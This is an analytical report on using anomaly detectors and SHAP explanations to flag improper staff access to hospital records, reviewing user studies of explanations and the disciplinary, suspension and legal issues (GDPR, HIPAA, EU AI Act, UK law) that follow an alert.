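The reviewers save about 176 hours a week, which matters because the National Data Guardian heard that organisations often lack the staff time to check alerts properly. But if the software closes every alert that has a link, they miss three of the eight improper accesses. It would be safer to move those alerts down the queue and show reviewers what the search found.

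A stronger link between the user and the patient should lower an alert's priority more. An appointment with the user yesterday is good evidence of a proper reason for the access. Shared membership of an inferred group is weaker evidence, and an earlier access to the same record should not count unless that access had a proper reason. When the search finds no link, the screen should list the tables searched. If the list includes appointments, orders and referrals but not the rota, the reviewer knows to ask the ward manager whether the nurse was on shift before suspecting misuse.

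The hospital can then run its fixed rules on the alerts that have a link. If the three improper accesses were to the records of colleagues on the user's own ward, a co-worker rule would send all three back to the top of the queue. It would also send back some alerts for staff who were properly treating a colleague, and the reviewer would have to find out what those staff were doing in the record.

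## What explanations do to reviewers' decisions

Researchers have tested explanations on fraud analysts, security analysts and students, mainly by comparing their decisions with and without one. SHAP charts have generally left accuracy about the same, and some kinds of explanation have made people more confident anyway. A hospital might show reviewers a score, a SHAP chart and the results of a care-link search to improve their decisions, and these studies have tested only part of that approach.

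### A test of eight kinds of Shapley value

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets covering maternal health, income, two kinds of lending and real card payments.

For each case, participants saw a model's risk score and the feature values. In all but the control cases, they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". They then chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

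The researchers tested eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in what they substitute for an absent feature:

| Substitute for an absent feature | Accuracy | Median time | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 (0.71–1.52) | 1.16 (1.07–1.26) | 1.20 (0.94–1.53) | 0.57 (0.46–0.70) |
| The feature's average | 1.05 (0.71–1.55) | 1.03 (0.95–1.11) | 1.49 (1.16–1.91) | 1.17 (0.93–1.48) |
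| Any value in its range (uniform) | 0.84 (0.58–1.22) | 1.11 (1.02–1.21) | 1.02 (0.79–1.31) | 0.79 (0.63–0.99) |
| Values from a real case (marginal) | 0.76 (0.53–1.09) | 1.01 (0.93–1.09) | 1.11 (0.87–1.42) | 1.18 (0.94–1.49) |
| Real values, drawn separately for each feature (joint-marginal) | 1.19 (0.81–1.74) | 1.06 (0.97–1.16) | 1.20 (0.92–1.56) | 1.52 (1.19–1.94) |
| Values from similar cases (conditional) | 0.99 (0.68–1.44) | 1.05 (0.97–1.13) | 1.58 (1.23–2.02) | 1.23 (0.98–1.54) |
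| Values that would change the model's output (counterfactual) | 1.02 (0.69–1.50) | 1.00 (0.92–1.08) | 1.55 (1.20–2.00) | 1.25 (0.97–1.61) |
| Values from cases in a chosen score range (filtered conditional) | 0.79 (0.54–1.15) | 1.04 (0.95–1.14) | 1.30 (1.02–1.65) | 0.68 (0.54–0.86) |

(Accuracy, confidence and clarity are odds ratios, and time is a multiplier. The comparison is with no explanation, except for clarity, where it is with the average explanation. The 95% intervals follow from the published standard errors.)

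Every accuracy interval includes 1, so the study didn't detect a gain or a loss from any version. But the intervals are wide enough that it could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm. If people were right in 80% of cases without an explanation, the results would be compatible with accuracy with an explanation of anywhere from 68% (the bottom of the marginal interval) to 87% (the top of the joint-marginal one).

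All eight odds ratios for confidence are above 1, but only four of their intervals exclude 1, so "consistently" is a little too strong a word for the abstract to use about the increase in confidence. The largest effect, an odds ratio of 1.58, is still substantial. If people felt strongly confident in 30% of cases without an explanation, it would raise this to about 40%. The marginal version, which is the interventional SHAP that a hospital would most likely use, had a small and uncertain effect on confidence.

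Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it enough. More confidence without more accuracy is consistent with automation bias but doesn't prove it. Proof would require evidence that people followed the model's mistakes more often when they saw an explanation. Participants did much worse when the model's score was further from the truth (odds ratio 0.19), but those cases may have been hard for people and models alike.

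None of the cases came from access logs, and the models were supervised, so their scores estimated risk. A hospital reviewer whose score shows only how unusual an access was has to judge the risk themselves, and an explanation could affect their decision differently.

### Faithful charts were not clearer

The same study tested whether standard measures of explanation quality, including deletion and insertion tests, predicted people's ratings. None predicted higher clarity or confidence. Substituting zeros gave the best result on the deletion test, but people found those charts the most confusing. The filtered conditional version did best on the insertion test, but people also found it confusing. Confidence was lower for charts that concentrated the credit on a few features, although designers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use.

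Faithfulness still matters, because a clear chart that names the wrong features could be worse than no chart. But a good deletion score doesn't show that reviewers will understand a supplier's product. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared the measures with clarity and confidence, not accuracy, so they can't rule out that more faithful charts lead to better decisions.

### Earlier tests with students and fraud analysts

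Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, asked 102 undergraduates to judge ten alerts from a model that predicts income, first with the score alone and then again with SHAP. Their accuracy went from 59% to 61%, and an equivalence test showed that any real difference was probably smaller than five percentage points. This is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference. A second experiment, with 57 people and 13 features instead of five, also found no significant effect.

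Two further studies used professional fraud analysts and real payments to an online retailer. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) used a sample in which half of the payments were fraudulent. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) used the same three analysts but kept the real fraud rate of 15%. They also let the analysts escalate doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they would at work.

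| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per case, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 62.0% | 76.6% | 79 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 51 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 67 |
| Details, score and random features | – | 82.7% | 56 |
| Details, score and irrelevant features | – | 81.2% | 62 |

(The times include ten minutes for each escalated case.)

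In the first study, the score seemed to make analysts less accurate and adding SHAP seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant. In the second, the score helped and SHAP only slowed the analysts down. Charts of random features and of irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in a payment's timestamp, did about as well as SHAP.

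The analysts could tell that those last two charts were poor, and felt less confident with them than with real explanations, but their decisions were no worse. They felt sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with a method called TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The increase with SHAP was small enough to be chance.

These results come from only three analysts, so they could partly reflect those analysts' personal habits. The analysts also saw the SHAP charts before the other explanations, so practice may account for some of the differences in speed. Feedzai employees worked on both fraud studies and the one with eight versions, so the three studies aren't independent confirmations.

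In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for reasons they could easily check against other data. *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, by Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, reports similar requests from 18 security practitioners. Fifteen thought highlighting the important features would help, but participants also wanted context about the event and advice on what to do next, neither of which a SHAP chart contains. Some feared that a wrong explanation would lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack, or that explanations would just create more work.

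### Studies that found a benefit

Some recent studies of security alerts did find that extra help improved people's decisions. None of them isolates the effect of SHAP.

Of these studies, only *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) used SHAP. Thirteen people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion-detection system, classified suspicious network traffic. They were right 86.5% of the time when software chose the most relevant features for them, compared with 65.4% when they saw every feature, and they took 142 seconds per alert instead of 187. The software used SHAP to set out the evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending an answer, which may have encouraged people to think for themselves.

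However, participants also rated the explanations in the condition with every feature, so the improvement probably came from showing fewer features, not from adding SHAP. The improvement is based on 52 decisions in each condition. When participants could switch between the selected features and the full list, their accuracy returned to 65.4%, though they always did that part last and may have been tired.

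Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four displays with 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students:

| Display | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% |
| Written reason | 71% |
| Counterfactual | 78% |
| Combination | 82% |

A counterfactual describes what would have changed the result, for example that the alert would have had a lower priority if the internet address were not on a list of known threats. Participants needed more time and effort to use counterfactuals than the other displays. The study had no condition without an explanation, and Rajhans calls the design advice preliminary because the sample was small. The study gives some support to rescoring an access with a different hour or with a care link, which produces the same kind of explanation.

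The largest gain was in a Microsoft trial of its own AI agent, which sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) randomly assigned 167 security analysts to work with or without the agent. Those with it found between 3.1 and 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, depending on assumptions about the agent's accuracy and the share of malicious emails. Between 78% and 87% of the improvement came from not having to review emails the agent judged harmless. Its verdicts and explanations together accounted for the other 13–22%. A hospital may likewise gain more from a better-ordered alert queue than from better explanations.

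### How a reasonable-looking explanation can mislead

A long bar in a SHAP chart draws attention to its feature. In the second experiment by Weerts and colleagues, participants predicted whether school students would pass mathematics. For one student, 2 of 20 people mentioned absences when they decided without SHAP, compared with 11 of 29 when absences had a large SHAP value. This helps if the feature is important and people would have missed it. The danger is anchoring, or giving too much weight to the first thing one sees. A reviewer who starts from a long bar for "night" may spend the whole inquiry establishing why the clerk was at work at 03:20, when the more useful question is why the clerk opened that patient's record. Weerts and colleagues didn't find that the extra attention to absences made people ignore other features, so their experiment isn't evidence of anchoring.

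People may also take an intuitive explanation as evidence that an alert is correct, as participants in the first experiment did. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study of cardiovascular staff, quotes one clinician who liked a SHAP chart because its top feature "matches what I would have guessed at first glance" and another who didn't know what a SHAP value was. Agreement with an expert is some evidence that a model has learned something sensible, but it doesn't show that the model is right about a particular patient. In access auditing, a reason that matches most people's idea of snooping may also describe a float nurse on a normal shift.

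In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, clinicians followed an AI system's predictions 86% of the time on average when the predictions came with explanations, and they generally rated SHAP the easiest kind to understand. The researchers warn of automation bias. But a high rate of agreement is reasonable if the predictions are usually right, so cases where the system is wrong are more informative.

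Bono tested such cases by changing the agent's verdict on some malicious emails to "harmless" and attaching a plausible reason taken from a similar harmless email. Analysts who saw the verdict and the reason missed 46% of these emails, while analysts without the agent missed 17%. Calling a harmless email malicious had much less effect. Analysts with the agent misjudged 54% of those emails and analysts without it misjudged 48%, a difference that could be chance. The trial can't separate the effect of the reason from that of the verdict, and the wrongly cleared emails also came late in the queue.

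The closest hospital equivalent is a snooping alert with an innocent explanation attached, such as "this nurse works on the patient's ward". This kind of care-link evidence could also mislead reviewers, and may be most persuasive when a snooper has a real connection to the patient.

Reviewers could also mistake a feature's share for a cause of the person's behaviour or a measure of guilt. If "no care link" has a share of 0.132, the missing link raised the detector's score. This doesn't mean that the clerk opened the record because the link was missing, or that the clerk is 13% more likely to be guilty. The fraud analysts' charts may have encouraged this mistake by showing features that raised the risk score in red and those that lowered it in green, which could look like evidence for and against the person. These studies didn't measure how often people make this mistake.

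### Reason codes and summaries by language models

Software can use fixed rules to select short phrases, called reason codes, for the largest SHAP values. The Feedzai study showed people sentences of this kind alongside the bars, so its results can't show whether the sentences or the bars affected their confidence.

A fixed rule won't invent a fact, but it can leave out something important. For the ward clerk's alert, it would produce two codes, "night access" and "no care link", without showing that the combination mattered most. The wording should also describe what the software checked, as in "No appointment, order or referral found", because "no reason for access" sounds like a finding against the clerk.

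A language model can write a more natural summary, but it can also make more kinds of mistakes. Given only the numbers from an Isolation Forest's path-length chart, it might describe the most suspicious feature as reassuring because its share is negative. It might also change "the ward mismatch raised the score" to "the nurse had no business in maternity", which the detector never calculated.

Doctors seem to like written summaries of SHAP values. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* surveyed 12 cardiologists about reports that a language model wrote from SHAP values for heartbeats. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust in the prediction, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. These are opinions about a few examples, so they don't show whether the cardiologists would have noticed a mistake in the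 text.

Rajhans limited the GPT-written reasons to two or three sentences that moved from an observation to a conclusion, but novices still sometimes accepted them uncritically. The borrowed reasons in Bono are a more direct warning, because they contained no details that obviously conflicted with the emails, and analysts missed many of the attacks.

A hospital that wants written summaries could have a program check each sentence against the SHAP chart, including the feature's name, its value and whether it raised or lowered the score. This would catch errors in describing the chart, but not errors in the chart itself. The hospital could also tell the language model not to draw conclusions about the employee.

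### A trial with privacy officers

None of these studies tested hospital privacy officers, and the Belgian insurance investigators had no comparison group. A trial could show different reviewers the same alerts in one of three forms:

1. The log entries and the anomaly score.
2. The same, with a SHAP chart.
3. The log entries and the score, with the results of a care-link search instead of the chart.

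No reviewer would see the same alert twice, and the forms would rotate so that none was paired with easier alerts or better reviewers. A fourth group could see a chart of random features, as in the study by Amarasinghe and colleagues, to test whether the content of the SHAP chart matters.

The hardest part would be establishing the right answers. A separate team would have to investigate every alert, including those that most reviewers would close. It would also need evidence from outside the care-link search, such as rotas and interviews. Otherwise the comparison would unfairly favor the third form, because its reviewers would see the same evidence that was used to determine the answers.

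Improper accesses are also scarce. In the invented hospital, 8 of 1,008 weekly alerts are improper, so a random sample of 120 would contain about one. The trial could instead use 24 alerts for accesses confirmed as improper and 96 for proper ones. If 30 reviewers took part in the three main groups, ten would see each alert in each form, so there would be 240 decisions about improper accesses per form. At 15 minutes per alert, each reviewer would need 30 hours.

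One improper alert in five is far more than reviewers normally see, and might make them more suspicious. The two fraud studies with the same analysts reached different conclusions, perhaps partly because one used an artificial mix of cases. The researchers would therefore need to adjust the results to a realistic mix and then test the best form of explanation on live alerts.

The main results would be the share of alerts on improper accesses that reviewers send for investigation and the share of alerts on proper accesses that they send. Even a small increase in the second share matters. If SHAP led reviewers to send another 2% of the alerts on proper accesses for investigation, the invented hospital would open about 20 more investigations a week.

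Reviewers could also rate their confidence and write two sentences, one on why the detector raised the alert and one on why the person opened the record. Comparing the two would show how often reviewers confuse a feature's share with a motive. Some alerts should have misleading care links, such as a nurse looking up a neighbour who is a patient on her own ward, to test whether the third form leads reviewers to close them. The trial should report alerts whose investigations end without a clear answer separately, instead of counting the access as proper.

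## Investigation, discipline and accountability when the model is opaque

A reviewer who sends an alert for investigation starts a process that can end with a colleague losing their job. For example, the surgical nurse opened a maternity patient's record at 02:14, in a session with an anomaly score of 0.71. The score gives the hospital little help with the steps that remain, which are to search for a reason, ask the nurse's manager, interview the nurse, reach a finding, choose a sanction and perhaps inform the patient.

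### Before anyone speaks to the nurse

At triage, the score determines how high the alert goes in the queue. It doesn't give the reviewer a reason to close the alert, because it doesn't identify anything they could check for an innocent explanation. The feature values are more useful. If they show a surgical nurse and a maternity patient, the reviewer can check the rota. If the nurse was covering for a sick colleague, the reviewer can close the alert with a reason that someone else could verify later.

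Sometimes the reason explains only part of the alert. The nurse had also opened 140 records that night, which a shift in maternity may not explain. The reviewer can rescore the session without the ward mismatch, and if the score is still above the cut-off, the number of records opened needs its own explanation.

The reviewer should also search for a care link and read the log entries just before and after the access. If the nurse had the maternity record open for six seconds and then opened the record of a surgical patient with almost the same name, the first access was probably a mistake.

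The reviewer next speaks to the nurse's manager. A manager who is told that "one of your nurses scored 0.71" can do nothing except start to suspect the nurse. The reviewer could instead ask who from surgery was covering maternity that night, which the manager can answer without learning who is under suspicion. NHS England expects line managers to lead the disciplinary process, with advice from human resources (HR), so a manager who forms an opinion from the score might later decide the case.

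### Suspending people on suspicion

In September 2026, NHS England's chief executive, Jim Mackey, told all 205 English health trusts to immediately suspend staff suspected of snooping and cut off their access to NHS systems (Bennett, 2026, *Jim Mackey orders Nhs suspension for suspected snooping, 205 trusts warned*). Mackey said that people under suspicion shouldn't stay in post during an investigation that takes days or weeks. *NHS Staff who Snoop on Patient Records face Immediate Suspension* (Manga, 2026) describes the instruction as part of a "zero-tolerance" crackdown.

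There is a good argument for acting quickly, since a real snooper who keeps their access can go on looking, or warn friends who did the same. But the number of suspensions depends heavily on what counts as suspicion. If an alert were enough, the invented hospital from earlier would have to suspend staff over about 1,000 proper accesses every week. If it suspended people only when the search found no care link, it would still do so over about 300 proper accesses a week. Those suspensions would leave wards short of staff, and replacements working in unfamiliar departments would set off more alerts.

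A hospital could avoid this by requiring evidence besides the alert, for example that the nurse and the patient live at the same address and the nurse wasn't working in maternity. Acas, the public body that publishes the standard code on workplace discipline in Great Britain, advises employers to keep any suspension brief and make clear that it is not a punishment. The ICO asks health organisations for "proportionate action", which is hard to reconcile with suspending everyone a detector flags as unusual.

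### The interview

The most important question for the nurse is why they opened the record, and the hospital can ask it without a model. Dean (2026), *Investigation into NHS staff over access to teenager's records*, reports that a Bristol hospital trust is asking former employees why they opened the records of Oliver McGowan, a teenager who died in 2016. Two nurses and a nursing student are under formal investigation there, and a doctor who used to work for the trust has referred themselves to the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors.

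Under the Acas code, an employee must get enough information about the alleged misconduct to prepare an answer. "Your session had an anomaly score of 0.71" doesn't meet that standard, because nobody can check it without the detector and a nurse has no way to rebut it. A SHAP chart is slightly better because it gives the nurse some topics to address, but they could spend the interview arguing about how much one feature contributed to the score. A better allegation would cite the log and the rota: "At 02:14 you opened the record of a maternity patient. The rota has you on the surgical ward all night, and we found no appointment, order or referral connecting you to her."

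The nurse can dispute each part of that. If they say a midwife phoned for help with a wound, the investigator can ask the midwife. If they say someone else used their account while it was logged in, the investigator can check which computer was used and where the nurse was at the time.

Automated detection does have one advantage at this step, which is speed. Few nurses would remember why they opened a record three years ago, and forgetting isn't evidence of guilt. If a reviewer checks an alert within a week, the hospital can ask the nurse, the midwife and the ward manager while they still remember the shift.

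### The finding and the sanction

A British employment tribunal deciding whether a dismissal for misconduct was fair asks whether the employer genuinely believed in the misconduct, had reasonable grounds for that belief, and investigated as much as was reasonable. A high score can't supply reasonable grounds. In the invented hospital, only about one alert in 126 concerns an improper access, and even among alerts with no care link, only about one in 60 does.

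Criminal cases also need evidence of the person's state of mind, which a detector does not measure. The main offence, in section 170 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, is obtaining data "knowingly or recklessly" without the consent of the organisation responsible for it. NHS England expects employers to consider reporting unlawful access to the ICO and the police, but employers may deal with even serious cases internally. HSJ's *Nearly 50 staff at Liverpool trust disciplined for accessing victims’ care records* quotes the ICO as confirming that the trust had made no referrals about staff suspected of breaking data protection law.

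The score is no guide to the sanction either. A clerk who looks up one celebrity to sell the details may score lower than a bored clerk who browses fifty strangers' records. Motive, harm, repetition and honesty in the interview matter more. Bennett cites an investigation by Sky News and the *Health Service Journal* which found that NHS organisations in England had dismissed more than 200 staff for snooping since 2020 and sanctioned about 2,000 others, so roughly one in ten of those punished lost their job. The RCN tells nurses that each case will be considered individually, and warns that support workers without a professional regulator can still face discipline.

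The nurse may also ask why colleagues who opened the same patient's record that night aren't being investigated. Suppose two of them had scores of 0.69 and 0.66, and the cut-off was 0.70. If their accesses were equally hard to justify, scoring below the cut-off isn't a reason to treat them differently from the nurse. The hospital should therefore check everyone who opened the record before disciplining anyone. It should also check whether agency or night staff get more alerts for the same behaviour, because that could support a discrimination claim if those groups differ in ethnicity or sex from the rest of the workforce.

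### Telling the patient

Once the hospital finds that an access was improper, the patient usually needs to know who saw the record, when, what they saw and whether they shared it. The score doesn't help answer these questions, and a letter saying that software had found an access "anomalous" would mainly frighten patients.

Legal deadlines make slow review of alerts risky. Under the GDPR and its UK version, a hospital has 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to report it to the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the patient without undue delay. An alert alone probably doesn't make a hospital "aware", since nearly all alerts are false. In the United States, HIPAA gives hospitals up to 60 days after discovering a breach to notify the patient, but a breach counts as discovered once the hospital would have known of it through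 reasonable diligence. A hospital that left a correct alert unread for six months could have trouble arguing that the 60 days hadn't started.

### What people who handle these cases told the National Data Guardian

Many hospitals may not be able to follow all these steps. The National Data Guardian, Nicola Byrne, published *Confidentiality Matters* on 30 November 2026. The report is based on interviews and workshops with information-governance professionals and Caldicott Guardians (the senior people responsible for confidentiality in health and care organisations). It sets out nine themes and makes no recommendations.

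As mentioned earlier, contributors said that detection is often reactive and that organisations may lack the staff time to check alerts. A hospital that can't check its existing alerts won't benefit from more, and might do better to raise the alert threshold and investigate the remaining ones properly.

They also described a disconnect between information-governance and HR teams, which work under different frameworks and pressures. The same disconnect could easily arise in the nurse's case. An information-governance officer wants to know quickly whether there was a breach, whom to notify and how to stop it happening again. An HR officer has to protect the nurse's right to a fair process and the hospital's position if the nurse sues. If the information-governance officer sends HR a score and a SHAP chart, HR may treat them as a technical finding of guilt or decide that there is no case. NHS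 England asks HR to involve information-governance teams throughout an investigation, so that somebody who understands the alert can explain what it doesn't show.

The people who described this disconnect work in information governance, so HR staff might describe it differently. Byrne doesn't present the findings as definitive, but they come from people who handle these cases. Byrne also recalls a victim of a malicious breach who got a response far short of what the harm deserved. Byrne regards improper access as a systemic problem rather than the work of a few "bad apples", and doubts that a blanket response can suit cases that arise in such different ways.

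*Initial survey findings*, from UKCGC, the council that supports Caldicott Guardians, reports that 12% of the guardians surveyed had responded to an incident of inappropriate access in the past year. About a third were concerned about whether their organisation upholds the principle that people should see confidential information only if they need to know it. The 12% figure may mean that most organisations have few incidents, that other staff deal with them, or that nobody finds them.

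### What the law gives an employee or a patient

Several laws bear on these cases, and a human decision affects them differently:

| Rule | Applies from | Effect of a genuine human decision |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA's duty to sanction staff | 2003 (Privacy Rule) and 2005 (Security Rule) | None |
| GDPR Article 15: access to one's own data | 25 May 2018 | None |
| GDPR Article 22: limits on automated decisions | 25 May 2018 | Takes the case outside the rule |
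| UK GDPR Articles 22A–22D: automated decisions | 5 February 2026 | Takes the case outside the rule if the human involvement is "meaningful" |
| EU AI Act Article 86: explanation of a decision | Probably 2 December 2027 | None, if the decision still rests on the system's output |

HIPAA's Security Rule (45 CFR 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(C)) and Privacy Rule (45 CFR 164.530(e)) both require a hospital to apply "appropriate" sanctions to staff who break its policies, and the Privacy Rule also requires it to document them. Neither rule sets a scale of penalties. The duty to sanction arises from a violation, not from a high score, so the hospital has to establish the violation first. HIPAA gives the accused employee no right to an explanation of the alert. It also gives patients no general right to know which employees viewed their record, because regulators never adopted the access report they proposed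 in 2011.

### Access logs and the right to know who looked

European patients have a stronger position under Article 15 because of a case about a bank. An employee of Pankki S in Finland, who was also its customer, learned that colleagues had consulted his data several times in late 2013. He asked for details after the bank had dismissed him. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-579/21* (2023), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises the ruling that people are entitled to find out when and why somebody looked at their data. The ruling did not depend on the organisation being a bank, so it should also apply to hospitals.

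Bird & Bird's *CJEU subject access case* explains that the right of access covers log data but isn't absolute. A legal commentary on Mondaq adds that people can't normally demand the names of employees who viewed their data. They can if they need the names to exercise their rights effectively and the organisation takes the employees' rights into account. Disclosure may also be justified when an employee wasn't acting on the employer's authority.

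A patient who suspects that an ex-husband's new partner looked at their record wants the name straight away, but the case for disclosing it is strongest if the access was improper, which the hospital may not know until it has investigated. The patient is also entitled to a reason for the access, which the log doesn't contain. A hospital that fills the gap by writing "direct care" beside every nurse's name is guessing, and may be recording a legitimate reason for improper access.

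In *If you’re worried creeps, voyeurs, or ghouls have snooped*, the campaign group medConfidential suggests that patients write to the hospital's chief executive and Caldicott Guardian, with a copy to the National Data Guardian, to ask whether the hospital records every access and whether anyone opened their record in a particular month.

Article 15 also lets the nurse ask for a copy of any score and feature values that relate to them, because these are their personal data. This applies whether or not a human made the decision. The hospital may have to remove details about patients, and can sometimes withhold material that would prejudice an investigation.

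### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If a reviewer checks the alert, a manager interviews the nurse and a panel weighs the evidence, a dismissal is outside Article 22. But a suspension probably still counts as solely automated if the person approving it accepts every suspension the software proposes without looking at the evidence. Software that suspends an account by itself, like the OpenEMR prototype described earlier, is much more likely to break the rule, although a brief loss of access may not be significant enough to count.

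A supplier's score can itself count as an automated decision. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes the court's 2023 SCHUFA ruling, which applied Article 22 to a credit score because a third party "draws strongly" on such scores when deciding whether to enter a contract. A hospital that suspended everyone scoring above 0.70 would also be drawing strongly on the score. The ruling was about credit, so applying it to staff suspensions is a plausible inference.

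When Article 22 applies, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Case C-203/22*, a mobile phone company had refused a customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarises the result as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles, rather than to disclosure of the algorithm. CJEU's *Case C‑203/22* (2025) says that handing over a complex formula is not an adequate answer, and suggests that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

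That suggestion fits rescoring much better than SHAP. A hospital could rescore the access and tell the nurse, "With a patient on your own ward, the score would have been 0.58 and there would have been no alert." As the ward clerk's alert showed, the hospital couldn't safely get that figure by subtracting a SHAP bar from the score.

### The AI Act and the new UK rules

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk. An unsupervised detector that scores employees' use of records probably qualifies, though a supplier might argue that it is a security tool rather than a way of managing staff. The Act exempts from the high-risk class some systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, but never those that profile people. A set of fixed rules written entirely by people is not an AI system under the Act.

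Under the EU AI Act, employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. They must also keep any of its logs that they control for at least six months. Article 86 gives a person the right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so a nurse suspended because of an alert could request an explanation even if a manager signed the letter. If the hospital then dismissed the nurse based only on a confession and a witness, it could argue that the decision was no longer based on the system's output.

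These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed the main rules for such systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not among the postponed rules, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk were postponed. Employees therefore probably can't rely on it before December 2027 either.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new rules allow significant automated decisions in more circumstances, if the organisation informs the person, lets them make representations and contest the decision, and offers human intervention. A decision is solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and in judging this the organisation must consider how far profiling determined the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data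 such as health information. These might apply to a detector that uses a patient's ward or diagnosis, even though the decision is about the nurse.

The UK kept its own version of Article 15. British courts may take the two EU rulings into account but don't have to follow them, because the EU court issued both after the UK had left. Since 19 June 2026, organisations must also give people a way to complain about how they handle personal data, and must acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. Employment law still requires a fair disciplinary process.

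### When the supplier won't say how the detector works

Suppliers have commercial reasons to keep their models secret. Dun & Bradstreet gave a rejected customer only limited explanations and invoked trade-secret protection (Antunes, 2025). The EU court ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to an explanation.

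Houston's school district used a private company's confidential algorithm to score its teachers and could dismiss them partly on the basis of those scores. In 2017, a US federal judge allowed the teachers' constitutional claim to proceed because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The case settled before trial. This kind of claim is available only against public employers, so it would help a nurse at a county hospital more than one at a private hospital.

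The hospital, rather than the supplier, usually has to answer the employee, the patient and the tribunal. Before it buys the software, it therefore needs a contract that provides the feature values for each alert, the threshold, notice of model changes, the reference data behind any explanation, and a way to rescore an access with altered details. The supplier can provide all of these without disclosing its source code. Nottingham University Hospitals' *Nottingham Hospitals confirms first outcomes of inappropriate access investigations* reports that the trust is preparing a new system to identify suspicious behaviour and generate alerts. A hospital has far more power to insist on such terms at that stage than after its first contested dismissal. Developers can also produce misleading explanations, so someone other than the supplier should test them.

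Some secrecy is reasonable, because if employees knew that the cut-off was 60 records a night, a snooper could stop at 59. A hospital can publish the kinds of behaviour it monitors and disclose exact thresholds only to people under investigation and their representatives.

### Does the alert need explaining if other evidence proves the case?

Many investigators would say they don't need to know why the model raised an alert. Hospitals act on anonymous tips without learning why the informant called, and a vague tip doesn't make a later confession less credible. If a nurse admits to looking up a neighbour, and the log and address records support the admission, explaining the score adds nothing to the finding. It might even do harm if a professional-looking chart distracts the panel from the nurse's reasons.

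The opposing argument is that the hospital's reason for looking at this nurse also matters. An investigation is stressful and may involve a suspension, so even people who are later cleared have an interest in knowing why they were selected. Evidence found after an alert may also be less independent of the alert than it seems. Suppose the nurse opened 5,000 records last year and the hospital's databases can explain 94% of accesses, the headline figure from the Michigan study. A search of the whole year would still find 300 accesses with no explanation. Almost anyone would look suspicious after such a search, and the hospital searched this nurse's year because of the detector's alert.

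A detector also differs from a tip because it keeps running. If it flagged the nurse because of a rare workstation code, the hospital needs to know this even if the nurse turns out to be guilty, because otherwise the hospital will keep investigating people who use new computers.

A finding of misconduct should rest on evidence whose meaning doesn't depend on the detector. If it does, the disciplinary panel doesn't need the SHAP chart. The decision to investigate does need an explanation of the alert, because the alert may be the only evidence the hospital has at that point. To keep the two decisions separate, the investigator can limit the inquiry to the flagged session and extend it only if new evidence justifies it. A nurse under investigation should still get the explanation on request, along with a plain statement of how the alert affected the case.

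### What to keep in the case file

An alert can be impossible to reconstruct a few months later. The hospital may have retrained the detector, moved the threshold and added the missing care link, so the same access would get a different score. A file therefore has to preserve what the reviewer saw at the time:

| Keep | So that someone can later check |
|---|---|
| The original log entries, including those around the access | What happened, and whether it could have been a mistake |
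| Model version, training date and random seed | Which detector raised the alert |
| Score and threshold on that day | Whether the access really met the cut-off |
| Feature values exactly as the detector received them | Whether any were wrong, such as an out-of-date department |
| Reference data and explanation settings | What the alert was compared with |
| The explanation as it appeared on screen, and the number it divided | What the reviewer could have misread |
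| Results of the care-link search, with the tables searched and the date | Whether a link was missing or merely late |
| Other people who opened the record, and what the hospital did about them | Whether it treated similar accesses alike |
| The reviewer's reasons for closing or escalating the alert | Whether a person made the decision |
| The manager's information, the employee's account and any checks on it | Whether the investigation was fair |
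| The finding, sanction and notices to the patient and regulators | Whether the outcome followed from the evidence |

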